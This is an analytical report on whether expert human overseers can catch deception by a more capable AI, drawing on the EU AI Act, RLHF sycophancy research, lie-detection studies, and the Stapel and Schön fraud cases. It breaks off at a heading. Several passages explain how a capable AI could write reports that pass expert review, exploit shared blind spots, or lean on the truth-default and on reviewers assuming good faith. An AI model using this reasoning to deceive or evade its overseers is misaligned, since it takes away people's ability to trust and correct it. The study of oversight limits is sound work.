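# Are technical experts resistant to deception by a more capable system?

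## What it would mean for an expert to resist deception

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people monitor what AI systems do, and approve, correct or stop it. In many organisations, the last step belongs to a qualified person, such as an engineer, a doctor or an auditor, who reads what a system has reported and signs it off. European law relies on the same step. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can monitor them and interpret and override their output. *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The oversight duty begins to apply in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and in August 2028 for the rest, according to the *Article 14* page of an online edition of the Act.

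Article 14 names one way the overseer may fail, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It does not mention deception by the system. Perhaps competence also protects against deception, as many people who count on expert oversight assume. They expect a technical expert, meaning a person with trained knowledge of the subject, to notice a false report even from a system that is better at the task than the expert. If they are wrong, the expert's signature makes people more confident without making them safer.

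### Deception, error and the habit of pleasing

Philosophers mostly tie deception to intention. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Many philosophers use "mislead" for the wider category that includes accidents. A person can deceive without saying anything false. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary truthfully replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Checking whether her statement was true would not reveal the deception. Some research on AI excludes such cases. *Telling FIBS* (2026) covers only "knowing falsehoods", statements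 that a model itself believes to be false.

In this report, deception means systematically causing false beliefs in others in a way that serves the deceiver's goal. For an AI system, the test is behaviour, with no assumption of conscious intent. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) uses a similar definition because intention is hard to establish in a machine. It defines deception as a regular pattern of producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth, and does not require that the system literally have beliefs or goals.

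An honest error can produce the same false sentence as deception. In *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) discuss a language model that invents a reference. If it does so because it has no access to real ones, it has made a mistake, even if the user happens to be impressed. They call it deception when the false output becomes more likely the more it benefits the system, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the reader believes and does.

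Auditors distinguish fraud from error by intent. Their international standard on fraud, published in Malaysia as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), warns that procedures that work well against error may not work against fraud. This is because a fraudster, unlike someone who makes a mistake, chooses a place where the auditor is unlikely to look and prepares an explanation in case the auditor does.

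Output that misleads only because training rewarded approval is harder to classify. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters can reward only what looks correct to them, so a model may get better at looking correct than at being correct. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, call the result "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". Chatbots also tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, a related behavior that Park and colleagues count as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, exclude this tendency from what they call strategic deception, partly because developers can measure it and train against it.

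Smith and colleagues also suggest telling a habit from a strategy by checking whether the behaviour changes when its target becomes sceptical. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. A poker player who bluffs would change course, because the bluff depends on what the opponent believes. Output that misleads only as a by-product of approval training is more like the whining, and is related to deception but not a form of it. The boundary is blurred, since training has already fitted such output to human raters in general. Still, a checker can learn a habit and catch it the next time, whereas a deceiver who tracks the checker's beliefs will avoid whatever the checker has learned to catch.

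### What kind of expert

A checker is anyone whose task is to judge whether a claim or piece of work is sound. People who say an expert checker would notice deception may have any of three abilities in mind.

An expert could draw on three kinds of knowledge to resist deception. The most common is knowledge of the subject. An accountant knows when a company may record revenue, and a chemist knows what yield a reaction can give. Such knowledge supports a plausibility check, which means judging whether a claim is consistent with itself and with what the checker already knows. The second is knowledge of how to detect deception, which includes how people hide things, which documents they forge, and how to pursue a suspicion without giving it away. The third is knowledge of the particular deceiver, such as what this manager or this AI system tends to do and what it stands to gain.

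Auditing treats accounting knowledge and skill at investigating deception as separate. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text describes forensic skills as a combination of accounting, auditing and investigative skills, and lets the partner in charge decide whether a team needs a forensic specialist. It also requires auditors to learn about the particular company by comparing managers' past estimates with what later happened. In *Detecting deception*, Johnson and colleagues (2001) make a similar distinction within a single auditor's reasoning. On their account, an auditor catches fraud by interpreting an inconsistency in light of what the managers want and what they could have done about it. People learn to reason like this from deceptions in everyday life, not from accounting, but they need sound accounting knowledge to apply it to a financial statement.

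An engineer who reviews an AI system's work usually has the first ability but may have little of the other two. Under Article 14, overseers should understand the system's capacities and limitations, which is a form of knowing the particular deceiver. But the problems it mentions are "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and a successful deception need not look like any of these.

### How good is a good checker?

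A checker's detection rate is the share of deceptive items that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest items that it flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are deceptive. Measuring a detection rate requires knowing which items are deceptive, so researchers often use planted errors, which are flaws they insert on purpose.

Suppose an expert reviews 1,000 reports from AI systems and 10 of the reports are deceptive, a base rate of 1%. The expert flags 80% of the deceptive reports and 5% of the honest ones.

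| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Of about 58 flags, 8 are right. In general, with detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of flags that are right is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

which comes to 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or about 14%. Two deceptions pass with the expert's approval. If half of the reports were deceptive, the same expert would raise 425 flags and 400 of them would be right, or 94%. Nothing about the expert's skill has changed between the two cases.

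The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains the same kind of calculation for lie-detector tests. It supposes that 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, take a test more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in practice. Depending on where the examiners set the threshold, between 95% and 99.5% of the people who fail are innocent. At a given level of accuracy, moving the threshold to catch more spies also means accusing more loyal employees.

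Overall accuracy is a poor measure of resistance to deception when deception is rare. The expert in the table judges about 95% of the reports correctly, but a colleague who approves everything without reading it judges 99% correctly and catches no deception. A resistant expert therefore has to be one with a high detection rate and a false-alarm rate low enough for someone to follow up every flag.

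A deceiver may also try more than once. If the ten deceptive reports all come from one system, and the expert has an 80% chance of catching each one independently of the others, the chance of catching all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. At least one gets through in the other 89% of cases. The expert would need a detection rate of 93% to have an even chance of catching all ten, and 99.5% to have a 95% chance. Adding a second checker who is equally good, and whose misses are independent of the first one's, raises the chance of catching each deception to 96% and of catching all ten to 66%, but it also raises the share of honest reports flagged to almost 10%.

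The same figures can be read in the expert's favour. The chance that all ten deceptions get past a single checker is about one in ten million. If one catch leads people to reopen everything the system has done, a deceiver who must succeed repeatedly is likely to fail, like an embezzler who has to falsify the books every month. This doesn't protect against a system that needs to hide only one flaw in a piece of software, because one success is enough. The calculation also assumes that the expert catches or misses each deception independently. If all ten exploit the same blind spot, an expert who misses one will miss them all.

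### The argument for expert resistance

The belief that experts would notice has a respectable argument behind it. Facts hang together, so a false claim has to agree with a great many true ones, and a specialist knows more of these connections than a layperson does. The deceiver has to get every one of them right, while the expert needs to find only one that is wrong. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

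1. Deception leaves traces in the material that the expert examines.
2. The expert can recognise those traces.
3. The expert looks for them.
4. The expert acts on what turns up.
5. All of this still holds when the deceiver is more capable than the expert.

The argument depends on all of them. Detection fails if any of the first four fails, so even an 80% detection rate requires each to hold about 95% of the time.

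The first premise is less obvious than it sounds, because the traces of deception may be missing from a report and present only in the raw data, logs, code or third-party accounts behind it. An expert who reads only the report will then find nothing, however much they know. Finding the traces requires independent verification, which means checking a claim against evidence that the person or system making it does not control.

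Subject knowledge supports the second premise most directly and does little for the third. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' standard requires auditors to stay sceptical throughout and to investigate a document that looks false, but not to run procedures designed specifically to find false documents. That is reasonable when most documents are genuine, but it means a good forgery goes uninvestigated. The arithmetic above weakens the fourth premise. When 50 of 58 flags are false alarms, acting on each one takes time and uses up goodwill, and people learn to ignore them. Warnings can also reach the right office without leading to effective action, as happened for years with the American investment fraudster Bernard Madoff.

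The fifth premise concerns the capability gap, which is how much more task-relevant knowledge or skill the deceiver has than the checker. Fraudsters seldom know much more accounting than their auditors, which is one reason human fraud is an imperfect guide to AI.

### The argument against it

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, took the contrary view in a television interview that Park and colleagues quote. He said that an AI much smarter than people would be very good at manipulation, and that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

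The argument begins with the fact that the deceiver writes the report. A system that knows the subject better than the expert also knows what the expert expects, since the textbooks and professional standards that formed the expert's judgement are open to anyone. It can discard every draft that a specialist would question and submit one that a specialist would accept. Training may even make the expert easier to fool in this respect, because it makes their judgement more predictable. If the report has no visible inconsistency, the expert has nothing to recognise and so no reason to look further or act. Smith and colleagues report that a form of this view is common among AI researchers, who hold that a sufficiently capable schemer would be extremely difficult to tell from an honest model by behaviour alone.

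Experience does not readily correct the problem, because experts seldom hear about the deceptions that nobody caught. A long list of catches is therefore compatible with any number of misses. The gap may also widen as human reviewers lose skill. *The oversight paradox*, an essay published by the World Economic Forum, argues that reviewers stay competent by practising, and that organisations are now handing the work that gives them this practice to AI.

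The sceptical argument also depends on three disputable premises. The first is that a system that is better at a task must also be better at hiding things from a reviewer. This does not follow automatically, because a system could be a brilliant chemist and a poor judge of what a suspicious chemist will check. The second is that the deceiver can control, or at least predict, everything the checker consults. The third is that checking is nearly as hard as doing the work, when it is often far easier. Someone who could never have solved a difficult sudoku can confirm a finished one in a minute, and a junior clerk can catch a forged bank statement by asking the bank for the balance, without being cleverer than the forger.

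On this view, a checker of modest ability who can consult records the deceiver cannot alter may do better than a brilliant one who has only the report. A sceptic can answer that many claims have no such record. There is no record to check a forecast against until the date arrives, and there may never be one for a system's account of why it chose one design over another.

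## Judging from speech and behaviour whether a person is lying

Someone who cannot check a claim against records can still study the person making it. People listen for hesitation or a story that sounds rehearsed, and they expect detectives, judges and auditors to do this better than others. Psychologists have tested that expectation for decades, usually by recording volunteers who either lie or tell the truth and asking observers to judge who is lying.

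### Professionals and everyone else

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 observers without special equipment or training judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, about 40 observers each judged 16 statements, half of them lies and most of them under a minute long. On average the observers were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

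These observers detect 47% of lies but also judge 39% of truthful statements to be lies. The two rates are so close that an accusation is almost no evidence of a lie. If 1% of all statements are lies, about 1.2% of the statements these observers call lies really are.

Professional experience made little difference. The documents covered 2,842 people whose work exposes them to lies, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. In 20 comparisons, professionals and other people judged the same statements, and the professionals did very slightly worse, a difference well within chance. Across all the studies, professionals averaged 54.5% accuracy and others 53.3%, but most of that gap disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. In a separate meta-analysis, Aamodt and Custer found accuracy of about 55.5% for professionals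 and 54.2% for others.

Professionals did tend to be more suspicious, but suspicion makes people readier to judge any statement a lie without making them better at telling lies from truths. In the studies where observers caught more of the lies, they also disbelieved more of the truths.

An average could in principle conceal a few gifted individuals, but Bond and DePaulo doubt that such people explain the high scores in this literature. The best group of observers scored 73% and the worst 31%, but the extreme results came from small studies, where chance is more likely to produce them. A more serious limit is that the volunteers mostly lied about their opinions or about things they had seen and done. Knowledge of accounting doesn't help an auditor judge whether a student is lying about a friend. These experiments therefore test whether professionals can detect lies from speech and behaviour,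 and leave open whether specialists would notice a false claim about their own subject.

### Wrong cues or too few

Observers might do badly because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs to look for. The remedy depends on which it is, since better training could fix the first problem but not the second. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, separated the two with the lens model, a method that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for studying judgements made from uncertain cues. It splits an observer's accuracy into three factors:

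accuracy = (how well the cues predict lying) × (how well the cues predict the observer's verdict) × (how closely those two sets of predictions agree)

Each term is a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Pooling the available studies, Hartwig and Bond obtained

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93.

The last factor is high, so the behaviour that makes people seem deceptive is mostly behaviour that does accompany deception. The first factor is low. Even a statistical formula that combines many measured features of speech and behaviour predicts lying poorly. An observer who used the cues perfectly would raise the last two factors to 1 but still reach an accuracy of only 0.36. In other fields, people's judgements have an average accuracy of 0.56 on the same scale, and the cues predict the truth at 0.80.

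Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 from the other three numbers, assuming that the formula's errors about who is lying are unrelated to its errors about whom observers will accuse. If those errors are as strongly related as they are in other fields, the figure falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Observers' choice of cues would then explain somewhat more of their inaccuracy, but the shortage of good cues would still be the larger problem.

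The finding is surprising because people are so bad at describing how they judge whether someone is lying. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief about liars in 51 of them was that they avoid eye contact. Eye contact has no measurable relation to lying and only a weak relation to whom observers accuse. Their accusations depend more on whether a speaker seems uncertain, implausible or, above all, incompetent. The few studies that compared liars and truth-tellers on apparent competence found almost no difference between them. Observers therefore tend to give a deceiver who seems competent more credit for honesty than that impression justifies.

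If the cues are scarce, training people to look for them should help little, and it can do harm. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an experiment in which some observers learned to spot deception by the Reid technique, a widely taught method of police interrogation. The observers then watched interviews with people who had or hadn't committed mock crimes. Those with training were less accurate than those without it, and more confident.

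### Believing by default

Laboratory results may even overstate how well people detect lies, because the experimenter has already told the observers that some speakers are lying. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine summarises his truth-default theory. It holds that in ordinary life people presume others are honest until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction, or a warning from someone else. Levine considers this habit sensible, even though it lets an occasional liar go undetected. Most communication is honest, a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, and nobody could function while weighing the truth of every sentence they heard.

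The theory challenges the premise that an expert looks for traces of deception, since a careful deceiver does nothing to trigger suspicion. Someone who has read two hundred accurate reports from the same source has little reason to doubt the next one.

The experiments fit the theory but are a weak test of its central claim, which is about people whom nobody has asked to look for lies. Observers in Bond and DePaulo's studies called about 56% of statements truthful, which looks more like a slight tendency to believe people than a default, but the experimenters had made them choose between truth and lie. The share rose to about 65% when the observer was also the person the speaker was talking to.

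A lean towards belief also makes accuracy depend on how common lies are. Levine and Hee Sun Park express this as a weighted average, which with Bond and DePaulo's figures is

overall accuracy = 0.61 × (share of truths) + 0.47 × (share of lies).

If half the statements are lies, the observer judges 54% of all statements correctly. If only 1% are lies, the same observer judges almost 61% correctly, despite being no better at catching lies.

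### Stakes and follow-up questions

Critics of these experiments usually object that the liars have little to lose and that the observers cannot question them. The objection about stakes is the weaker one. Bond and DePaulo's review covered murderers' lies as well as students' fibs, and observers' accuracy on high-stakes lies was also within a few percentage points of 50%. In experiments that gave some liars a reason to care about being believed, those liars' lies were slightly easier to tell from truths. This difference did not appear in the wider set of studies, where people with more at stake looked less honest whether or not they were lying.

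Bond and DePaulo themselves accept the point about follow-up. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They say the discovery took days, weeks or months, and came from physical evidence or other people. Levine adds confessions to these sources, and says very few people catch a lie as it happens just by watching the liar.

Asking questions does not automatically help observers detect lies. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which observers who see someone being questioned become more inclined to believe that person but no more accurate. Questions seem to help when they produce something checkable. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information Rather than Passive Behavioral Observation*, tested this by letting expert interrogators conduct the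 interviews themselves.

Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, describes a study in which 33 students took a difficult quiz for cash prizes, each with a partner secretly working for the researchers. The experimenter left the room, giving the students a chance to look at the answer sheet, and four cheated. An interrogator who trained police and military personnel then interviewed each student for about four minutes. He asked how they had known the answers they got right, how someone might have cheated, and what their partner would say when questioned next. He also suggested that cheating for the money would be less serious than cheating to sabotage the study. All four cheaters confessed, nobody confessed falsely, and the interrogator judged all 33 students correctly.

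The first experiment had only four cheaters, and an interviewer who called everyone honest would have been right 88% of the time. The second experiment is more convincing. Five American federal agents, each with a different style, conducted 89 interviews, and someone had cheated in 40 of them. In 97.8% of the interviews, the agents correctly judged whether cheating had occurred, and in 95.5% they also identified who had done it.

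Levine and colleagues showed recordings from both experiments to students with no special skill. The 136 students who watched the first interrogator averaged 79.1% accuracy, and the 34 who watched interviews by the federal agents averaged 93.6%. Both figures are far above the usual 54%, which suggests that the interrogators' skill was in getting revealing answers rather than in interpreting them. Often the answer was a confession, which the agents obtained in 34 of the 40 cases. The interrogators did not need to know more than the students about the subject of the quiz.

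Vrij, Meissner and Kassin (2015) were not persuaded by this result, as they explain in *Problems in expert deception detection and the risk of false confessions*. According to Levine and Blair (2018), in *Accurate expert deception detection*, the critics attributed the result to the method and said the task was so easy that anyone could have done it perfectly. Levine and Blair reply that high accuracy is possible when the content of the answers is informative and the interviewer can seek an honest confession, and that real investigations often meet both conditions. Having untrained interviewers question the same kind of students would help to settle whether the experts' skill mattered.

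The interrogators obtained no false confessions in the 78 cases without cheating, but a sample of that size does not rule out a true rate of nearly 4%. At that rate, an organisation that interviewed 1,000 people to find ten liars could collect more than 30 false confessions.

Other experiments suggest that questioning can work without relying so heavily on confession. Interviewers who held back what they knew, to see whether a suspect would contradict it, reached 85% accuracy, according to Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015). This method works only when interviewers already have evidence. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) compared two ways of screening passengers in a randomised trial at international airports. Security agents who questioned passengers to test their accounts caught 66% of the deceptive ones, while agents who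 looked for suspicious behaviour caught fewer than 5%. Liars were rare in the trial, as they are among real passengers. Ormerod and Dando sell their method commercially, so the result should be replicated by researchers with no financial interest in it.

### Overruling an accurate machine

Using software to judge statements may not improve on human judgement. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four language models 700 written statements from earlier deception research. The models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the human average. Access to the main publications on seven theories of deception did not help (54.5%). The study did not include the strongest models of 2026, but its result is what one would expect if the statements contain few usable cues.

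*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested what people would do with a better lie detector by simulating one. The 373 participants, recruited online, each read ten accounts of experiences such as surgery or a car accident, half of them lies. Each account came with a verdict supposedly from an AI model. The researchers had set the verdicts to be right either 54% or 89% of the time, and they told each participant which accuracy to expect. A slider showed the verdict and its confidence, and participants gave their own answer on an identical slider.

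The researchers scored both sets of answers by the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold for calling something a lie, so the score does not depend on how suspicious the judge is. If one lie and one truth are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the judge rates the lie as more deceptive. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

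The accurate model scored 0.90 on its own, while participants who saw its advice scored 0.76. They probably did much better than they would have unaided, but they lost about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Participants who saw the inaccurate model's advice scored 0.57 against the model's 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment that Loconte and colleagues cite, a real classifier was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

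Participants mostly resisted the model's accusations of lying. The more confident the model was that a statement was a lie, the further participants moved from its verdict. The shift did not grow in the same way when the model was confident that a statement was true, so the greater room to move away from a verdict near the end of the slider does not seem to explain the pattern. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to call someone a liar based on a machine's verdict because they presume honesty and because a false accusation has negative social consequences.

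That hesitation could weaken the premise that experts act on what they find, because they might not act even on a reliable warning already on the screen. However, the participants were members of the public with no money at stake, so professionals with real cases might defer to the model more. They might also defer less, if experience has made them confident in their own judgement. In the experiment, participants who thought they were better than the model at spotting lies departed furthest from its verdicts.

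## Finding planted errors and fabricated data in research papers

Peer review depends on subject knowledge, which most lie-detection experiments leave out. Before publishing a paper, a scientific journal's editors usually send it to two or three researchers in the same field, who judge whether the methods are sound and the conclusions follow. Reviewers can take their time and look things up, but they usually see only the finished paper, without the underlying notebooks and data files.

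### Planted errors

In the 1990s, editors of medical journals began to measure how much reviewers notice by planting errors in manuscripts. Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998), at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), took a paper that the journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average, and 16% commented on none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports improved the result. Whether reviewers knew they were taking part in a study also made no apparent difference.

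In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues invented an entire paper for reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. It described a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine and contained ten major errors, of which the 203 reviewers found about a third. Sixty-eight percent of the reviewers missed that the results did not support the conclusions, although they could have noticed this by comparing one part of the manuscript with another.

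The BMJ later ran a larger experiment, which Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) describe in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. The researchers added nine major and five minor methodological errors to each of three published clinical trial papers. They randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a training workshop, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them the three papers one after another. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review.

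| Experiment | Reviewers | Major errors planted | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | about 3 | about a third |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 418 to 522 | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 418 to 522 | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 418 to 522 | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

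Training reviewers had only small effects. The BMJ's self-taught course helped them find more errors, but the improvement did not last, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, though the estimate was imprecise.

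Some reviewers are still much better than others. If all reviewers in the BMJ's larger experiment had been equally good, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4 in the number of errors they found in the first paper. The actual standard deviation was 1.9. Callaham and colleagues found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as poorly rated reviewers. Editors who track past reviews can therefore choose better checkers, which seems more useful than trying to train them.

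Using several reviewers also helps, but less than you would expect from a simple calculation. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a given error, and their misses are independent, three reviewers will find it 1 − 0.7^3 = 66% of the time. But some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each error in the easier half and no chance of finding the rest. The average is still 30%, but three reviewers will find only 47% of the errors, and adding reviewers will never raise that above half. Real reviewers show some of this pattern. The error they found most often in all three BMJ papers was biased randomisation, an unfair method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection spotted it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to count on reviewers to find most major errors, especially errors about the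 context of a study.

These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to keep looking. One reviewer of the BMJ's paper with eight weaknesses made this point in a letter to Times Higher Education. The reviewer had called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted them. That review counts as finding only three of the eight weaknesses, although it reached the right verdict and gave the editors all they needed.

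But stopping early cannot be the main explanation. If it were, the reviewers who recommended rejection would have reported fewer errors than the others, and in the BMJ's larger experiment they reported more. It also cannot explain why 16% of reviewers in the earlier experiment found nothing. Separately, none of the three experiments compared the altered papers with sound ones, so they measured how many planted errors reviewers caught but not how many flaws the same reviewers would have reported in a paper without any.

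### Why an error is easier to find than a deception

Nobody tries to hide a planted error, so it is not a deception in the relevant sense. The altered BMJ trial reports described their biased randomisation openly, and a reader who knew how to run a trial could recognise it. A dishonest researcher would describe a sound randomisation that never took place. The methods would be correct on paper, so a reviewer would have nothing to object to, however much they knew about clinical trials.

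For this reason, the detection rates of 25% to 33% probably overestimate how often reviewers would notice a competent fabrication. But some fabrications may be easier to detect than these rates suggest. Fabricators can be careless, and invented numbers sometimes contain patterns that real measurements would almost never produce. One such pattern may be enough to discredit a whole body of work, whereas a reviewer who finds one of the nine planted errors has still missed eight. The reviewers also had no particular reason to be suspicious. Someone who already doubts a paper may read it very differently, so the rates are better evidence of what experts notice in ordinary reading than of what they could find in an investigation.

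No comparable experiment has measured how often reviewers catch fabricated studies. The evidence comes mainly from frauds that reviewers approved and someone else later exposed. These cases cannot provide a detection rate, but they show what information the experts had and why they did not act on it.

### Diederik Stapel and the data nobody else collected

Diederik Stapel was a prominent Dutch social psychologist who worked at the universities of Amsterdam, Groningen and Tilburg. After his fraud came to light in 2011, each university appointed a committee to examine his work. The committees' chairs, Pieter Drenth, Willem Levelt and Ed Noort, summarised the results in a letter to *The Psychologist*. Of Stapel's 137 publications, 55 were fraudulent and another 10 showed serious evidence of fraud. Ten doctoral dissertations he supervised were also at least partly fraudulent, though the students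 did not know it.

Stapel kept control of the data. He would plan an experiment with a colleague or student, claim to have carried it out himself, often at a school, and hand over a finished dataset he had made up. The other person then analyzed it in good faith. Even a co-author who was an excellent statistician might have no original questionnaires to compare with the dataset.

The publications had 70 co-authors and went through reviewers at mostly leading journals, and many also came before the 18 committees that examined Stapel's doctoral students. According to the investigation's report, "no suspicion of fraud whatsoever arose" among all these people. Some people closer to Stapel did have doubts before 2011, but nobody followed up their warnings. The investigation began only after young researchers had gathered evidence and reported him.

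Stapel's fraud was not especially clever. According to a news report quoted in Behind the Black's *An investigation has concluded that a fired Dutch researcher falsified data*, the committees' early findings were that many of the datasets, when inspected carefully, contained improbably large effects and other statistical irregularities. Colleagues who could not reproduce his results tended to blame themselves. When they called his data "too good to be true", they were complimenting his skill.

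Blame for the late discovery of Stapel's fraud shifted as the investigation went on. In its account of the interim findings, the University of Groningen (2011) attributed this delay to his manipulative style and abuse of his position. A year later, the university's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) reported the committees' joint conclusion that science had "failed" on a major scale in the circles around him. Besides the outright fraud, the committees had found careless methods and selective use of data in most of the publications, and much of the carelessness was plain to see in the published papers.

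In *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*, the social psychologist Stroebe replied that the committees were judging with hindsight. They already knew that most of the research was fraudulent, whereas reviewers had been reading papers by a star with an unblemished reputation. Stroebe and two colleagues had studied 40 major cases of scientific fraud, few of them in psychology, and found that peer review had exposed hardly any. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published a paper by the American cardiologist John Darsee with a family tree that included a 17-year-old father with children aged 8, 7, 5 and 4. Stroebe argues that reviewers miss such things because fraud is so rare that they do not consider it, because they see only one of the fraudster's papers at a time, and because fraudsters usually report effects that everyone finds plausible.

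Stroebe is right that the committees' reading was not a fair test of what reviewers could have noticed. A fair test would mix Stapel's papers with honest ones from the same years and give them to reviewers who did not know which were which. It would also measure the false-alarm rate, which matters because carelessness is weak evidence of fraud if honest researchers are often careless too. The committees had more material than reviewers, which can make a great difference, as the anaesthetist John Carlisle found when he screened clinical trials for false data. But hindsight doesn't explain everything, because the young researchers who reported Stapel detected the fraud without a committee's findings, while his reputation was intact. They were also close enough to him to ask where the data came from.

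### Hendrik Schön and the repeated curves

Stapel's results were believable and rarely important enough for many laboratories to test. Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs in the United States, reported results that other physicists urgently wanted to reproduce. From about 2000, he and his co-authors described organic materials that worked as superconductors, lasers and transistors made from a single molecule. In September 2002, an outside committee chaired by the physicist Malcolm Beasley reported that it had examined 24 allegations against Schön and found misconduct in 16 (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*).

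The committee cleared all 20 co-authors of misconduct. They had seen very little of the work they put their names to. Other people supplied the crystals and other starting materials, but Schön made the devices, measured them and processed the data almost entirely alone, and no colleague witnessed any of the most significant results. One of the key machines was at Schön's former university in Konstanz, Germany. According to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002), the senior co-author, Bertram Batlogg, had asked Schön for additional data and experimental details. Batlogg had a distinguished reputation in the field and was well able to judge the answers, but he relied on Schön to provide them. Several physicists later wondered why Batlogg had never gone to Konstanz to watch. Another co-author, Christian Kloc, had seen Schön taking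 measurements and working long hours, which probably made it easier to trust him.

The peer reviewers had even less information. *Physics Today* asked Donald Levy, editor of the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, whether they should have caught the fraud. He said no, because reviewers have to assume good faith, and evaluating a paper becomes almost impossible once they allow for the possibility of fraud. He thought screening every paper for fraud would slow all of science in order to catch a few offenders. If he is right, the premise that experts look for traces of deception does not hold for peer review, which is designed to work without that search.

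Other laboratories tried the technique and failed, but this was an ambiguous warning because the method might simply have been very hard to master. When Bell Labs managers heard of problems with Schön's work in the autumn of 2001, they blamed sloppiness and poor record-keeping. The decisive evidence came the following spring, when physicists inside and outside the company noticed that figures in different papers looked alike. Durrani (2002) reports in *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct* that they first saw similarities between graphs in two papers in *Science* and one in *Nature*. A referee who had only one of these manuscripts could not have made the comparison.

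The committee found more once it had recovered data files from early electronic drafts of the papers. One figure showed how the electrical resistance of a plastic, polythiophene, changed with temperature under different conditions. When the committee divided one of its curves by 3.96, the result matched another curve at every point but one. Elsewhere Schön had reported measurements so regular that he would have needed about 5,000 of them to reach that precision. In another paper he had replaced part of a curve with the output of a formula because, he told the committee, "a smoother curve would look much better". Paul McEuen, one of the physicists who first raised the alarm, had found the substituted curves but had no idea that Schön had also fabricated data.

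The committee could not check the results against the original measurements. Schön had deleted virtually all his raw data, reportedly because his computer was short of memory, and no working device was left. He still insisted that he had observed the effects. The strongest evidence against him therefore depended on his having reused curves. A more careful fabricator could have used a simple computer program to add fresh random noise to each curve. The failed replications would still have raised doubts, but they could have gone on for years without proving that Schön was dishonest.

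Journals may have missed other frauds like Schön's. Martin Blume, then editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society, told *Physics Today* that its journals hardly ever received hints of fabricated data, "although we don't know what's not being caught".

### Invented references

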